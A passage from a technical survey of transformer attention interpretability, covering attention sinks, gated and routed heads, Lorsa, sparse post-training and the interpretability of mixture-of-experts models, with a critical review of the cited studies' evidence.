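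A sink does not always mean that a head is idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast, meaning that many tokens receive the same useful vector from one position. Both appear as a vertical stripe in the attention pattern, so telling them apart requires looking at the value vectors. A do-nothing sink has a very small value vector, while a broadcasting sink has one of ordinary size and adds nearly the same vector to every token. In pretrained image models, setting a do-nothing sink's value vector to zero barely changed the final representations, but zeroing a broadcasting sink's changed them substantially.

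When Fesser and colleagues trained an image model with gates, do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcasting sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. A stripe in that model's attention patterns is therefore more likely to be meaningful, but there are more stripes to explain. Language models may behave differently because each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens.

A gate can replace a sink only if it depends on the destination token. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, trained models with 10 to 350 million parameters and found that sinks remain when the gate depends only on the value being read. With Qiu and colleagues' gate on the values, 29.7% of attention still went to the first token. This makes sense because a gate on a source token's value reduces that value for every destination, so the head still needs another way to contribute at one token and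 not at the next.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, asked whether an elementwise gate weakens the effects of sinks more than everything else. They compared two groups of patterns of variation across tokens, those that closely follow the attention paid to sinks and those that don't. After they rescaled the entries of the attention output to a common scale, the sink-related patterns kept 74% of their strength through the gate and the others kept 94.5%. Averaging the gate into a single number nearly removed the difference. Without the rescaling, both groups kept about 5%, so the selective effect depends on the rescaling.

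Removing attention sinks doesn't guarantee better predictions. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added gates to 1.5-billion-parameter models. In models initialized with unusually small random weights, gating sharply reduced attention to the first token and lowered the loss by about 0.047. With ordinary starting weights, gating lowered the loss by only about 0.004.

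### Released models with gates

Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers in blocks of four, according to its model card. Three layers in each block use Gated DeltaNet, which uses less compute and keeps a running summary of the text instead of an attention pattern. The fourth uses gated attention. Each of the 12 gated attention layers has 16 query heads, so the model has 192 gated heads. Alibaba Cloud's announcement describes the same combination. For the larger Qwen3.5-397B, the research firm SemiAnalysis cites Qwen's model card for the same three-to-one arrangement over 60 layers, which gives 15 layers of gated attention.

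Step 3.5 Flash has one gate per head, and its developers report that these gates consistently did better than fixed sink tokens. Fu, Zeng and colleagues also list Qwen3.6 among the gated models. They report that OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 instead add a learned sink without a value vector to the softmax.

Developers have practical reasons to use gates. Qiu and colleagues found that gated models could train at learning rates where ungated ones failed. The gated models also performed better on longer texts. After the context window was extended to 128,000 tokens, a gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for an ungated one.

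Models with gated attention still use their heads unevenly. Fu, Zeng and colleagues averaged the gate values in Qwen3-Next and found that some heads were consistently open while many others stayed mostly closed. In their own training runs, this imbalance appeared early in gated models and more gradually in ordinary ones. They suggest that an ordinary model first has to build a gate, by shrinking the first token's value vector and learning to attend to that token, before some heads can dominate.

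These models would be good subjects for the description and prediction tests, because anyone can download Qwen3-Next and log its gates. Qiu and colleagues report how gate values vary between layers, but not which words produce high values in which heads. They suggest that gates filter out context irrelevant to the current token. A headwise gate can't do this selectively, because it scales down everything the head has collected by the same factor.

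### Attention as a hierarchy of experts

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Theory of Gated Attention*, prove that even an ordinary attention layer is a mixture of experts, with three levels. Entry m of the output for token t is

$$y_{t,m}=\sum_{h}\sum_{k}\omega_{h,k,m}\sum_{j}A^{h}_{tj}\,\big(a_{h,k}^{\top}x_j\big)$$

The hierarchy's levels are the heads h, the entries k of each head's output, and the source tokens j. Each expert is a single number computed from a source token using column k of the value matrix, written a. The attention pattern acts as the router at the lowest level. At the other two levels, the weights ω are fixed entries of the output matrix, so routing between heads does not depend on the input.

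In this theory, gating makes the experts non-linear. A gate after attention replaces the innermost sum with a function φ of that sum, such as a sigmoid. Qiu and colleagues' gate instead multiplies the head's output by a number computed from the destination token. The theorems therefore cover a similar design, not the one in the released models, although Nguyen, Pham and colleagues use them to explain the released design's success.

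Their main result is that the number of examples needed to recover the experts to within an error ε grows at most like ε⁻⁴ when the experts are non-linear, but exponentially when they are linear. In a simulation with two heads, the error fell roughly as n⁻⁰·⁵ with gating and n⁻⁰·¹² without it, where n is the number of examples. At these rates, ten times as much data would divide the error by about 3.2 with gating and 1.3 without it.

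Data determine the weights of a gated layer much more precisely under this result, but that does not necessarily make the layer easier to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues trace the difficulty of determining the weights without a gate to an ambiguity that interpretability researchers can largely avoid. If an expert is linear, doubling a and halving ω leaves the output unchanged, so the data can't separate them. Researchers who study the value-output circuit look at the product of the two matrices, in which the doubling and halving cancel. The theory also assumes that the data come from a model of the same form with a known number of heads. Even if data can determine an expert's weights, the expert may still do something that nobody can describe.

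### Directional routing

Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, gives each head four learned directions and a router that decides how much of each to remove from the head's output. If o is the head's output, d₁ to d₄ are the directions, each of length 1, and r₁ to r₄ are the router's weights, then

$$o'=o-\sum_{k=1}^{4}r_k\,(o\cdot d_k)\,d_k,\qquad r=\sigma\Big(5\cdot\mathrm{MLP}\big(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\big)\Big)$$

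where MLP is a small four-layer network. If the output has a component of 3 along a direction and the router's weight is 0.8, a component of 0.6 remains. (This is exact only if the head's directions are at right angles. In the trained model they average 76 degrees apart, so removing one also affects the others a little.)

The router averages all the token vectors and makes one decision for the whole sequence, as in the 2020 design by Peng and colleagues. Its weights can show that a text looks like code, but not which heads matter at a particular bracket.

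Taylor trained a routed model with 433 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens, along with an ordinary model with 417 million parameters. The routed model has 12 layers of 12 heads, with four directions per head, for a total of 576. Taylor then tested induction and the prompt "The capital of France is". The table includes the logit for "Paris", the model's raw score for that word before the softmax turns scores into probabilities.

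| Intervention | Induction accuracy | Logit for "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 4.73 | 0.00119 |
| All router weights set to 0 (routing off) | 0.0% | −6.21 | 0.00000 |
| All router weights set to 0.5 | – | 4.10 | 0.00084 |
| All router weights set to 1 | – | 5.34 | 0.00006 |
| Three induction heads removed | 92.5% | – | – |
| Control heads removed | 86.6% | – | – |

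Even without any intervention, the model's top choice was "the", not "Paris". Turning routing off still made the probability of the correct answer collapse on all eight factual prompts. Removing the head that seemed most responsible for moving the answer into place raised the probability of "Paris" to 1.22 times its normal level, and the average across the eight prompts was 1.07 times. Taylor concludes that the coordination mechanism is irreplaceable, while the components it coordinates can be replaced.

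### Does the router matter more than the heads?

The induction results don't support the second half of that claim. Removing the three supposed induction heads lowered performance by 0.9 percentage points, but removing the control heads, which should have mattered less, lowered it by 6.8. Taylor may have picked the wrong heads, or other heads may contribute more to induction. Either way, the experiment can't show that induction heads are interchangeable, and the control result suggests that some heads matter.

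The comparison is also uneven, because switching routing off changes the output of all 144 heads at once, while the head ablations remove only a few. A fairer test would switch off suppression in one head and compare the damage with that caused by removing the head. Taylor reports no head ablations in the ordinary model, so we don't know whether routing made single heads less important. Michel and colleagues had already found that most heads in a trained translation model can be removed one at a time with little effect.

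Switching routing off also puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. The average router weight in each layer is between 0.51 and 0.67, so setting the weights to zero makes the affected components, on average, about two to three times as large as those later layers received in training. Taylor replies that the model could have learned small weights and not depended on routing. But a sigmoid router probably starts training with weights near 0.5, so the model would have started with suppression and had to learn to work without it.

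Setting every weight to 0.5 is a better test of whether the router's decisions matter, because it keeps suppression at a familiar strength but removes all choice. The logit for "Paris" then fell only from 4.73 to 4.10, and the word kept about 70% of its probability. For this prompt, the model needs suppression but hardly needs the router to decide how much. (The logit alone can mislead. With all weights at 1, it rose while the probability fell to a twentieth, because other words gained more.)

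The layer-by-layer ablation points the same way. Switching off routing in layer 9 alone raised perplexity from 15.0 to 57.6, and doing so in layer 8 raised it to 30.3. Layer 6 came next at 21.2, and the other layers stayed between 15.2 and 18.1, except for layers 0 and 1, where perplexity fell slightly. Yet layer 9's weights vary least between kinds of text, 127 times less than layer 0's. If the weights were completely constant, the suppression would be a fixed matrix:

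$$o'W_O=o\,\Big(I-\sum_{k}r_k\,d_k^{\top}d_k\Big)W_O$$

Here o and each d are row vectors, and I is the identity matrix. The bracket could be multiplied into the output matrix and the router deleted without changing the result. Much of layer 9's "routing" may therefore be ordinary output processing that training happened to store in the direction vectors. Taylor also set layers 7, 8 and 9 to 0.5 together, which raised the loss by only 0.067, or about 7% in perplexity.

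### Figures that don't fit together

One of Taylor's results seems to show that the router's choices are essential, but it appears to conflict with another. With the same fixed weight for all directions, the best perplexity Taylor found was 3,575, at a weight of 0.6. This is 238 times the normal 15.0, an increase in loss of about 5.5. Switching off routing in all 12 layers raised the loss by only 3.87, which would put perplexity at about 720. Switching routing off is the same as using a fixed weight of zero, so the best fixed weight should do at least as well.

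The lower figure fits the other results better. Converting the single-layer perplexities to losses and adding the increases gives about 3.2, reasonably close to 3.87. The fixed-weight search may have used different text or contained an error, but Taylor doesn't explain the discrepancy. Taylor notes that changing a trained model's weights can't show how well a model trained with fixed weights would do. Training such a model would show whether the router is needed.

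The directions provide somewhat better evidence for interpretability. Taylor passed each one through the output matrix, scored every word in the vocabulary against the result and labelled the direction by its top ten words. One direction's top words include "and", "but", a full stop and a comma, and another direction marks the ends of sentences. Automatic sorting put 88% of the directions in the category of content words, which is too broad to show much about what they do. Taylor also overrode the router's weights for the 25 directions labelled as articles, and the probability of an article as the next word fell by 6.2% over 50 sequences. This ablation tests a description, but it lacks a comparison with 25 random directions and doesn't show whether other words were affected.

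The router's weights also correctly classified 23 of 24 texts as maths, code, prose or facts. That isn't surprising, because the router's input is the average of the token vectors, which already differs between such texts. A router with random weights might do nearly as well.

These results all come from one training run per model, and they may overstate the benefit of routing. Taylor's formula averages over every token in the sequence, including those after the word the model is predicting, so if the code follows the formula, the router could leak information about that word. Several results are consistent with such a leak. Routing cut perplexity on short test passages from 42.7 to 20.6, yet average accuracy on seven benchmarks was slightly lower than the ordinary model's, at 40.8% against 42.1%. The benefit was largest for the first ten tokens, which have the most text after them, and small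 after the hundredth. In a 26-million-parameter version, a router that handled each token separately had a perplexity of 9.46, against 7.95 for the one that averaged over the sequence.

Taylor's other explanations are that averaging loses information about position and that per-token routing may be harder to train in a small model. Training the router on a running average of only the current and earlier tokens would help distinguish these explanations from a leak.

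## Lorsa and sparse post-training: sparsity added to make attention readable

Developers mostly added routers and gates to save computation or improve predictions, but two projects from 2025 made attention sparse to make it easier to understand. Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, uses thousands of very small heads to imitate a trained attention layer, and only about a hundred of them contribute to any one token. Sparse post-training continues to train an existing model until more than 99% of its attention weights are zero. Both projects respond to the problem that a head may be the wrong unit to interpret, which a router over whole heads doesn't solve.

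### Attention superposition

Interpretability researchers call a property that a model represents, such as whether the text is Python code, a "feature". Many think feed-forward layers store more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. They call this superposition, and attention superposition is the same idea applied to attention heads. If attention superposition is common, a researcher who studies one head at a time will find parts of several operations in each head and may not find a complete operation in any of them.

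Anthropic's researchers first illustrated superposition in attention heads with a small model trained on rules such as "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 1, predict 4" and "if 0 came earlier and the current token is 2, predict 5". A single head can't follow both rules by attending to 0, for the same reason that the head for "keep … in mind" also promotes "keep … in bay". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains how two heads can do it. One always attends to the current token, so at 1 it raises the score of 4 whatever came before. The other attends to 0 if there is one and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels what the first head added. Because the two heads together carry out a simple conditional, though each looks odd alone, the researchers were no longer certain that superposition was the right description.

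Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a cleaner case, which Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly constructed. They invented five attention operations, each with random, sparse attention patterns and a random, sparse value-output circuit, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce their combined effect. The model receives the five patterns ready-made. It learns a matrix M with two rows and five columns, and uses it to mix the five patterns into two and the five value-output circuits into two. If A_i is the pattern of operation i, C_i its value-output circuit and m_i column i of M, the two heads together compute

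$$\sum_{r=1}^{2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{5}M_{ri}A_i\Big)X\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}M_{rj}C_j\Big)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(m_i\cdot m_j)\,A_iXC_j$$

The terms with i = j are the five operations. The other twenty are interference, in which one operation's pattern gathers information and another's circuit processes it. Five columns with two entries each can't all be at right angles, so some interference is unavoidable. If the columns pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, the unwanted terms would have weights of 0.31 and −0.81. The model can still work well if the unwanted terms add little error. Its last step helps by setting negative results to zero, which removes some of the interference, and sparse circuits help because each involves only a few numbers. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly tended not to see superposition when the value-output circuits were dense.

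So two heads can share five operations, at least when the attention patterns are given. A real head has to compute its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax, and can't freely add and subtract patterns as this model does.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a network with 100,000 features to imitate attention layers in an 18-layer model. Each feature moved information using its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. A second experiment suggested that operations also spread across layers, because one dictionary of features for the heads of layers 4 and 10 together needed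 about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries. Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat these results like a report to colleagues at a lab meeting.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, wrote that they still had "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of a feature spread over several heads. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, which are averages over many features. Luger and colleagues are looking for a single behaviour that is clear only when several heads are viewed together. Heads that cooperate on a complex task don't qualify if each makes sense by itself.

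### Polysemantic heads with and without superposition

Luger and colleagues also point out that a head can be polysemantic without any superposition. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. But a head can write in many directions. The head that handles line breaks, split words and years could write each kind of result in a different direction, and later layers could then distinguish them from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the head does write them in different directions.

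Making attention readable requires splitting polysemantic heads into their separate functions. If there is also superposition, so that an operation is shared between heads, its parts must be collected from those heads as well. Selecting whole heads does neither directly, although training with a router might change how operations are distributed among the heads.

Another head in the same study shows that tokens can be misleading labels for what a head does. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities belong to one country when one of them does not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The head was much harder to follow on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", attended strongly to the word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of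 a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A list of the tokens this head attends to most would contain "a" without showing why. Lists of the tokens that a router sends to a head have the same weakness in every layer after the first.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

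The usual way to look for better units than neurons or heads is a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites a vector from the model as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a long learned list. In the top-k version,

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}(W_ex+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_dz+b_d$$

where x is the original vector and the rebuilt vector x̂ should be as close to it as possible. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. Researchers describe a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

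Jermyn and colleagues trained such autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers and found the features broadly interpretable, including some for induction. The features were less useful than the team had hoped for tracing how a model reaches its answer. An autoencoder starts from the finished output, so it can't explain why a head attended where it did. Different heads can also contribute to the same feature on different prompts, so a feature can't be assigned to a fixed set of heads.

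Lorsa is a version of an approach that Jermyn and colleagues had tried, which imitates an attention layer with a wider one made of many simple heads. Some of their heads were interpretable, but training proved difficult, and they set the approach aside although they thought it could probably work.

### How Lorsa works

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, take a trained model, leave it unchanged, and train a Lorsa layer to predict the output of one of its attention layers from the same input. The Lorsa layer works as follows:

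1. Each head computes an attention pattern from queries and keys in the usual way.
2. From each source token the head reads a single number, where an ordinary head reads 64 or 128.
3. The head averages these numbers using its attention pattern. The result is the head's activation.
4. For each destination token, the layer keeps the K heads with the largest activations and drops the rest.
5. Each remaining head writes its activation along one fixed direction, and the layer adds up the results.

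In symbols, with column vectors w_V and w_O for the direction a head reads from and the direction it writes to,

$$z_t^h=\sum_{j\le t}A^h_{tj}\,(x_j\cdot w_V^h),\qquad \hat y_t=\sum_{h\in \mathrm{TopK}(z_t)}z_t^h\,w_O^h$$

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the original layer's output. The first formula also shows how much each source token contributes to a head's activation. If a head gives "Potter" an attention weight of 0.8 and reads a value of 5 from it, "Potter" contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4. An attention sink that receives a lot of attention but has a value near zero contributes almost nothing, even though it stands out in the attention pattern.

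| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate query-key circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in original layer | 2.25M | 64M |
| Parameters in Lorsa layer | 18M | 512M |

Lorsa has far fewer query-key circuits than heads because 64 heads share each circuit in Pythia, and 128 do in Llama. A group of heads that shares a circuit is almost the same as an ordinary head whose value-output circuit is split into single dimensions, most of which are inactive at any given token. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional queries and keys too, but the error rose steeply when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads.

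Lorsa selects a subset of heads, as a router does, but a router selects them before they run. Lorsa has to compute every head's activation to find the largest, so it saves no computation, and it has eight times the original layer's parameters.

Choosing heads late avoids a problem with the routed induction circuit, where something had to signal in advance that the current token was a repeat. A Lorsa induction head can attend to any earlier occurrence before the selection is made. If there is none, its activation should stay low and it isn't selected. The list of active Lorsa heads therefore reflects the results of attention, unlike a router's log, which records choices made before the heads ran.

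### What the small heads do

Many of the heads that He and colleagues found are narrow versions of familiar ones. In Pythia-160M, they found induction heads for "you", for surnames and for Italian text, a head that continues number sequences, and heads for abbreviations in parentheses. In Llama-3.1-8B, some heads attend from all later tokens back to words on one subject, such as the presidency.

The clearest example is arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. Given the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads bring information about the two numbers to the equals sign but do not add them. For the first number, one head responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. For the second number, the other three heads respond to numbers from 38 to 63, numbers from 55 to 99, and numbers ending in 2, which leaves only 62.

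Even these heads are not always simple. The head that responds to a second number ending in 2 follows that rule for addition, but its rule changes with the operation. In subtraction it responds when the smaller number ends in 2, in multiplication when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when the second number is 2. This could count as one job or four, depending on how broadly one defines a job.

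He and colleagues also measured interpretability automatically. They showed the language model GPT-4o eight texts in which a head was highly active and asked it to describe the head. GPT-4o then used its description to predict the head's behaviour on four more such texts and four random ones. They did the same for sparse autoencoder features, with 100 heads or features in each group, and made 24 comparisons of the scores across Pythia's 12 layers. Lorsa scored higher in six and lower in three, and the other 15 showed no significant difference.

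This is a prediction test, which none of the routed designs has had. It supports He and colleagues' conclusion that Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as autoencoder features. But it didn't include the 12 original heads that the Lorsa heads replace, so it provides little evidence of how much easier the Lorsa heads are to understand. Scores also fell in deeper layers for both Lorsa and the sparse autoencoders.

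### How many original heads each one draws on

For every Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, He and colleagues estimated how much of its output came from each original head, and counted the original heads needed to reach 90%. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one. A quarter needed two, and another quarter needed three or more. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the share spread over several heads at about 25%, which may refer only to the last group.)

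They take this as evidence of attention superposition, but redundancy among the original heads could also explain it. If two original heads do the same work, Lorsa can imitate both with one head and use its limited number of active heads for something else. For example, Lorsa's induction head for "you" draws almost equally on two original heads that are both induction heads. These two heads share a function, but each is understandable alone, so this would not be the example that Luger and colleagues are looking for.

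The one-dimensional output can cause the opposite problem, splitting a single operation into many pieces. A head that copies words has to pass on many different words, so it has to write in many directions. Luger and colleagues note that Lorsa has to break up such an operation, and that it might make more sense as a single behaviour. The separate induction heads for "you", surnames and Italian look like an example. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural dividing line between operations that need one dimension and those that need many, but found a continuous range, so a fixed size of one will suit some operations and split others.

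### Error and unused heads

Lorsa left 11.3% of the variation in the original layer's output unexplained when its query-key circuits started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original model's circuits and were trained further, and 12.4% when the original circuits were kept fixed. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original circuits don't contain. But the gap between trained and fixed circuits is small, and most of the output is predictable with the original circuits fixed.

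Lorsa and autoencoders trained on the same layers tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so some part of attention may not be describable with a few active units. Lorsa has other limits, according to He and colleagues. Heads that share a query-key circuit may not be independent, and Lorsa cannot capture operations spread over several layers. Early attempts also failed to find pairs of Lorsa heads that work together, as a previous-token head and an induction head do, though they did trace such a circuit in a two-layer model. The abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* adds a new type of head, induction heads that match characters inside a token.

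Most Lorsa heads never became active, so the figures of 6,000 and 32,000 overstate how many units the method found. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, work first released in August 2025, connect this to the shape of the data. They measured how many directions a set of vectors really uses, with

$$\text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_kp_k\log p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

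where the σ's are the singular values, which measure how much the vectors vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all directions vary equally, the effective rank is the full number of dimensions. Attention outputs reached only about 60% of that number, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Random starting directions therefore point partly into space that attention hardly uses. In layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B, 76% of features stayed unused in an autoencoder with 32,768 features trained on attention outputs, but only 0.06% in one trained on the residual stream.

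Wang and colleagues initialised the features in the directions that attention uses. Combined with an optimiser that updates only active features, this cut the share of unused features from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with a million features. For Lorsa, they assigned a group of small heads to each original head, copied the original head's query and key weights to the group, and initialised the group's reading and writing directions in the space the original head uses. This left fewer heads unused and reduced the error.

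This is a clear practical gain, but it complicates the question of superposition. A Lorsa layer that starts as a copy of the original division into heads may stay closer to it, so a count of how many original heads each small head draws on could be lower for that reason alone. Researchers would need to compare results from both kinds of starting weights before drawing strong conclusions from the count.

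Lorsa has since become easier to use. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents circuit graphs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B in which Lorsa heads replace attention and similar sparse units replace the feed-forward layers. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates the release to April 2026.

### Sparse post-training

Lorsa explains a model by building an imitation of part of it. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They add a gate to every entry of every attention pattern. The gate is open or closed at random, with a probability that depends on how well the query and key match:

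$$G_{tj}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_t\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad y_t=\sum_jG_{tj}\,A_{tj}\,v_j$$

The softmax is unchanged, so the original model's weights can still be used. But after some gates close, the remaining attention weights don't have to add up to one, and a head with all its gates closed contributes nothing, so it doesn't need an attention sink. In the sparse GPT-2, attention to the first token was close to zero from the sixth layer on, while in the original it stayed high through the later layers.

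Training then minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit τ on the model's prediction error L:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{t,j}\sigma(q_t\cdot k_j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L\le\tau$$

A multiplier enforces the limit automatically, increasing the pressure to close gates while the error is below τ and reducing it when the error rises above τ. Unlike top-k selection, this method doesn't require choosing how many source tokens a head may use, and the number can differ between heads and texts.

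Draye and colleagues applied this method to GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, using texts of 64 tokens, and to OLMo-7B, using texts of 512. On average, GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention entries and OLMo kept 0.44%. A GPT-2 head has 2,080 permitted pairs of source and destination in a 64-token text, so at that rate it uses about five. The researchers say the method works "without sacrificing performance", which is nearly right. They allowed the error to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, which amounts to an increase in perplexity of about 2% and 4%. In a first test on longer texts, a sparse Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters found hidden facts in texts of up to 8,192 tokens about as reliably as a dense version trained on the same data (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, 92.2% against 92.5% on another).

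### Circuits before and after

To measure circuit size, Draye and colleagues replaced each head's output one at a time, ranked the heads by the effect, and counted how many top heads they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a prompt that repeats a string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads and the sparse one needed 9. Across four other tests, including name-completion prompts like the one about Anna and Tom, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention entries. The sparse circuits still tended to be smaller when the researchers ranked heads by their average effect over many prompts for the same task.

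This comes much closer to a fair circuit-size test than anything published on routed heads. Both models are tested with the same method and the same 90% threshold, and their prediction errors are very nearly equal. The reduction in attention entries is partly a direct result of training, which had already set almost all of them to zero. The reduction in heads is more informative because training didn't penalize the number of heads.

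Two things could still exaggerate this result. Ranking heads one at a time undervalues heads that can replace each other, and a dense model may have more such heads. The sparse GPT-2 was also trained for 1.2 million more steps on short texts, and it was not compared with a dense GPT-2 given the same extra training.

The nine remaining heads look like induction heads, with every token attending a fixed distance back. But the second string of letters in this prompt has the same order as the first, so a head that matches letters and a head that always attends a fixed distance back would produce identical patterns. Prompts with gaps of different lengths would distinguish the two.

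Sparse attention also made it easier to trace how features influence each other. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the dense model. Calculating a graph of these influences took minutes instead of hours because most entries were known in advance to contribute nothing.

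These circuits explain the new, sparse model, so they can't show why the original GPT-2 gave an answer. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads in the two models on two tasks, only 40% to 50% were the same. At the level of single attention entries, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Training had rearranged the computation as well as trimming it. They accept this change because their aim is a model that is easier to understand. They also warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of a model's behaviour, even for the sparse model.

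### Routed heads under the same tests

Routed heads are larger and less sparse than Lorsa's. For each token, Lorsa keeps about 1% of its heads in Pythia and 0.4% in Llama, and each head writes in one direction. The routed designs described earlier typically keep between a quarter and three-quarters of their heads, and each head can write in 64 or more directions. A router could turn the line-width head on for tokens that are years and off for most others, but whenever the head ran, it could still perform any of its three behaviours. So the interpretability of Lorsa's heads is not evidence that the heads a router selects are interpretable.

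If a dense model spreads an operation over heads 3 and 7, a router has to select both heads whenever the model uses that operation. Training might move the whole operation into one head, which would make that head easier to interpret. But training might equally lead the router to select the two heads together, in which case researchers would have to study them as a pair.

Lorsa could help show which happens. Researchers could train it on the same layer of LLaMA3-8B before and after the Mixture-of-Head conversion, and on that layer in a dense model trained for just as long. They could then compare how many original heads each Lorsa head draws on. The converted layer would be harder to imitate, because Lorsa would also have to reproduce the effect of the router turning heads off. Higher error on that layer could hide a change in how functions are divided among the heads, so researchers would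 need to match the errors before comparing.

Sparse post-training shows that a model can learn simpler circuits when training favours fewer connections. In the sparse GPT-2, several heads were almost entirely inactive on a given prompt. Routing with top-k selection and a load-balancing loss instead favours a fixed number of heads per token and even use of all heads. Each selected head usually still attends to the whole text.

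The two methods can be combined, since the gates act inside heads and the router acts between them. Draye and colleagues suggest combining their method with sparse mixture-of-experts models. A useful experiment would be to train four versions of one model (dense, routed, sparse, and both) to the same prediction error and measure their circuits in the same way. If the circuits in the combined version were no smaller than those in the sparse version, the router would add a decision to explain without simplifying the circuits.

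## What routers over feed-forward experts reveal

Most released mixture-of-experts models route only their feed-forward layers, so researchers have studied those routers far more than routers over heads. Four studies from 2026 reach different conclusions about whether feed-forward experts specialise in anything a person could describe. They disagree largely because they measure different things, and only some of their findings should apply to attention heads.

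### Cleaner neurons and narrow tasks

The most optimistic results come from Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They compared routed and dense feed-forward layers across 12 models, using 58 token properties in four categories: parts of speech, code, ordinary text and the typesetting language LaTeX. For each property, they trained a simple classifier on only k neurons, with k between 1 and 64. If one neuron is enough, that neuron tracks the property closely, but if the classifier needs many, the layer spreads the property across them.

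A single neuron was often nearly enough in the experts, but not in the dense layers. OLMoE-1B-7B did better on this test than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral-8x7B, which runs 25% of its experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

Some of this advantage may come from how the models were tested. Herbst and colleagues report the best layer for each property, and in routed models the best expert too, so OLMoE has 1,024 candidates while a dense model has one per layer. They also test each expert only on tokens that the router sent to it. Their F1 score combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases found, and a perfect score is 1. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the property, a classifier that always answers yes scores 0.95. The scores would be comparable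 only if the classes were balanced again after this filtering.

They then had a language model describe whole experts in OLMoE and two other models. They gave it the 20 passages in which the expert changed the residual stream most and the words that the expert's output promoted. A second language model used the description to distinguish ten new passages in which the expert was active from ten in which it was not. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. They tended to describe narrow tasks, such as closing LaTeX brackets, completing the names of chemicals, or continuing lists of Iranian provinces and districts.

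This is a prediction test on whole experts. A further experiment checked what the experts contribute to the output. For 30 OLMoE experts, the researchers used the descriptions to generate sentences containing a word that should activate the expert and a word it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should run at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the word's score is in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert stayed off about 80% of the time, while random selection would leave it off 87.5% of the time. The experiment mostly confirms that the descriptions predict selection. It doesn't show that the model needs these experts, because the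 researchers didn't test the model without them.

Herbst and colleagues also use statistics to argue that late experts perform tasks rather than cover subjects. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how much the words an expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters. But this would be true of almost any expert, because counting the words in a cluster together hides the differences between them.

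### The same experts in every subject

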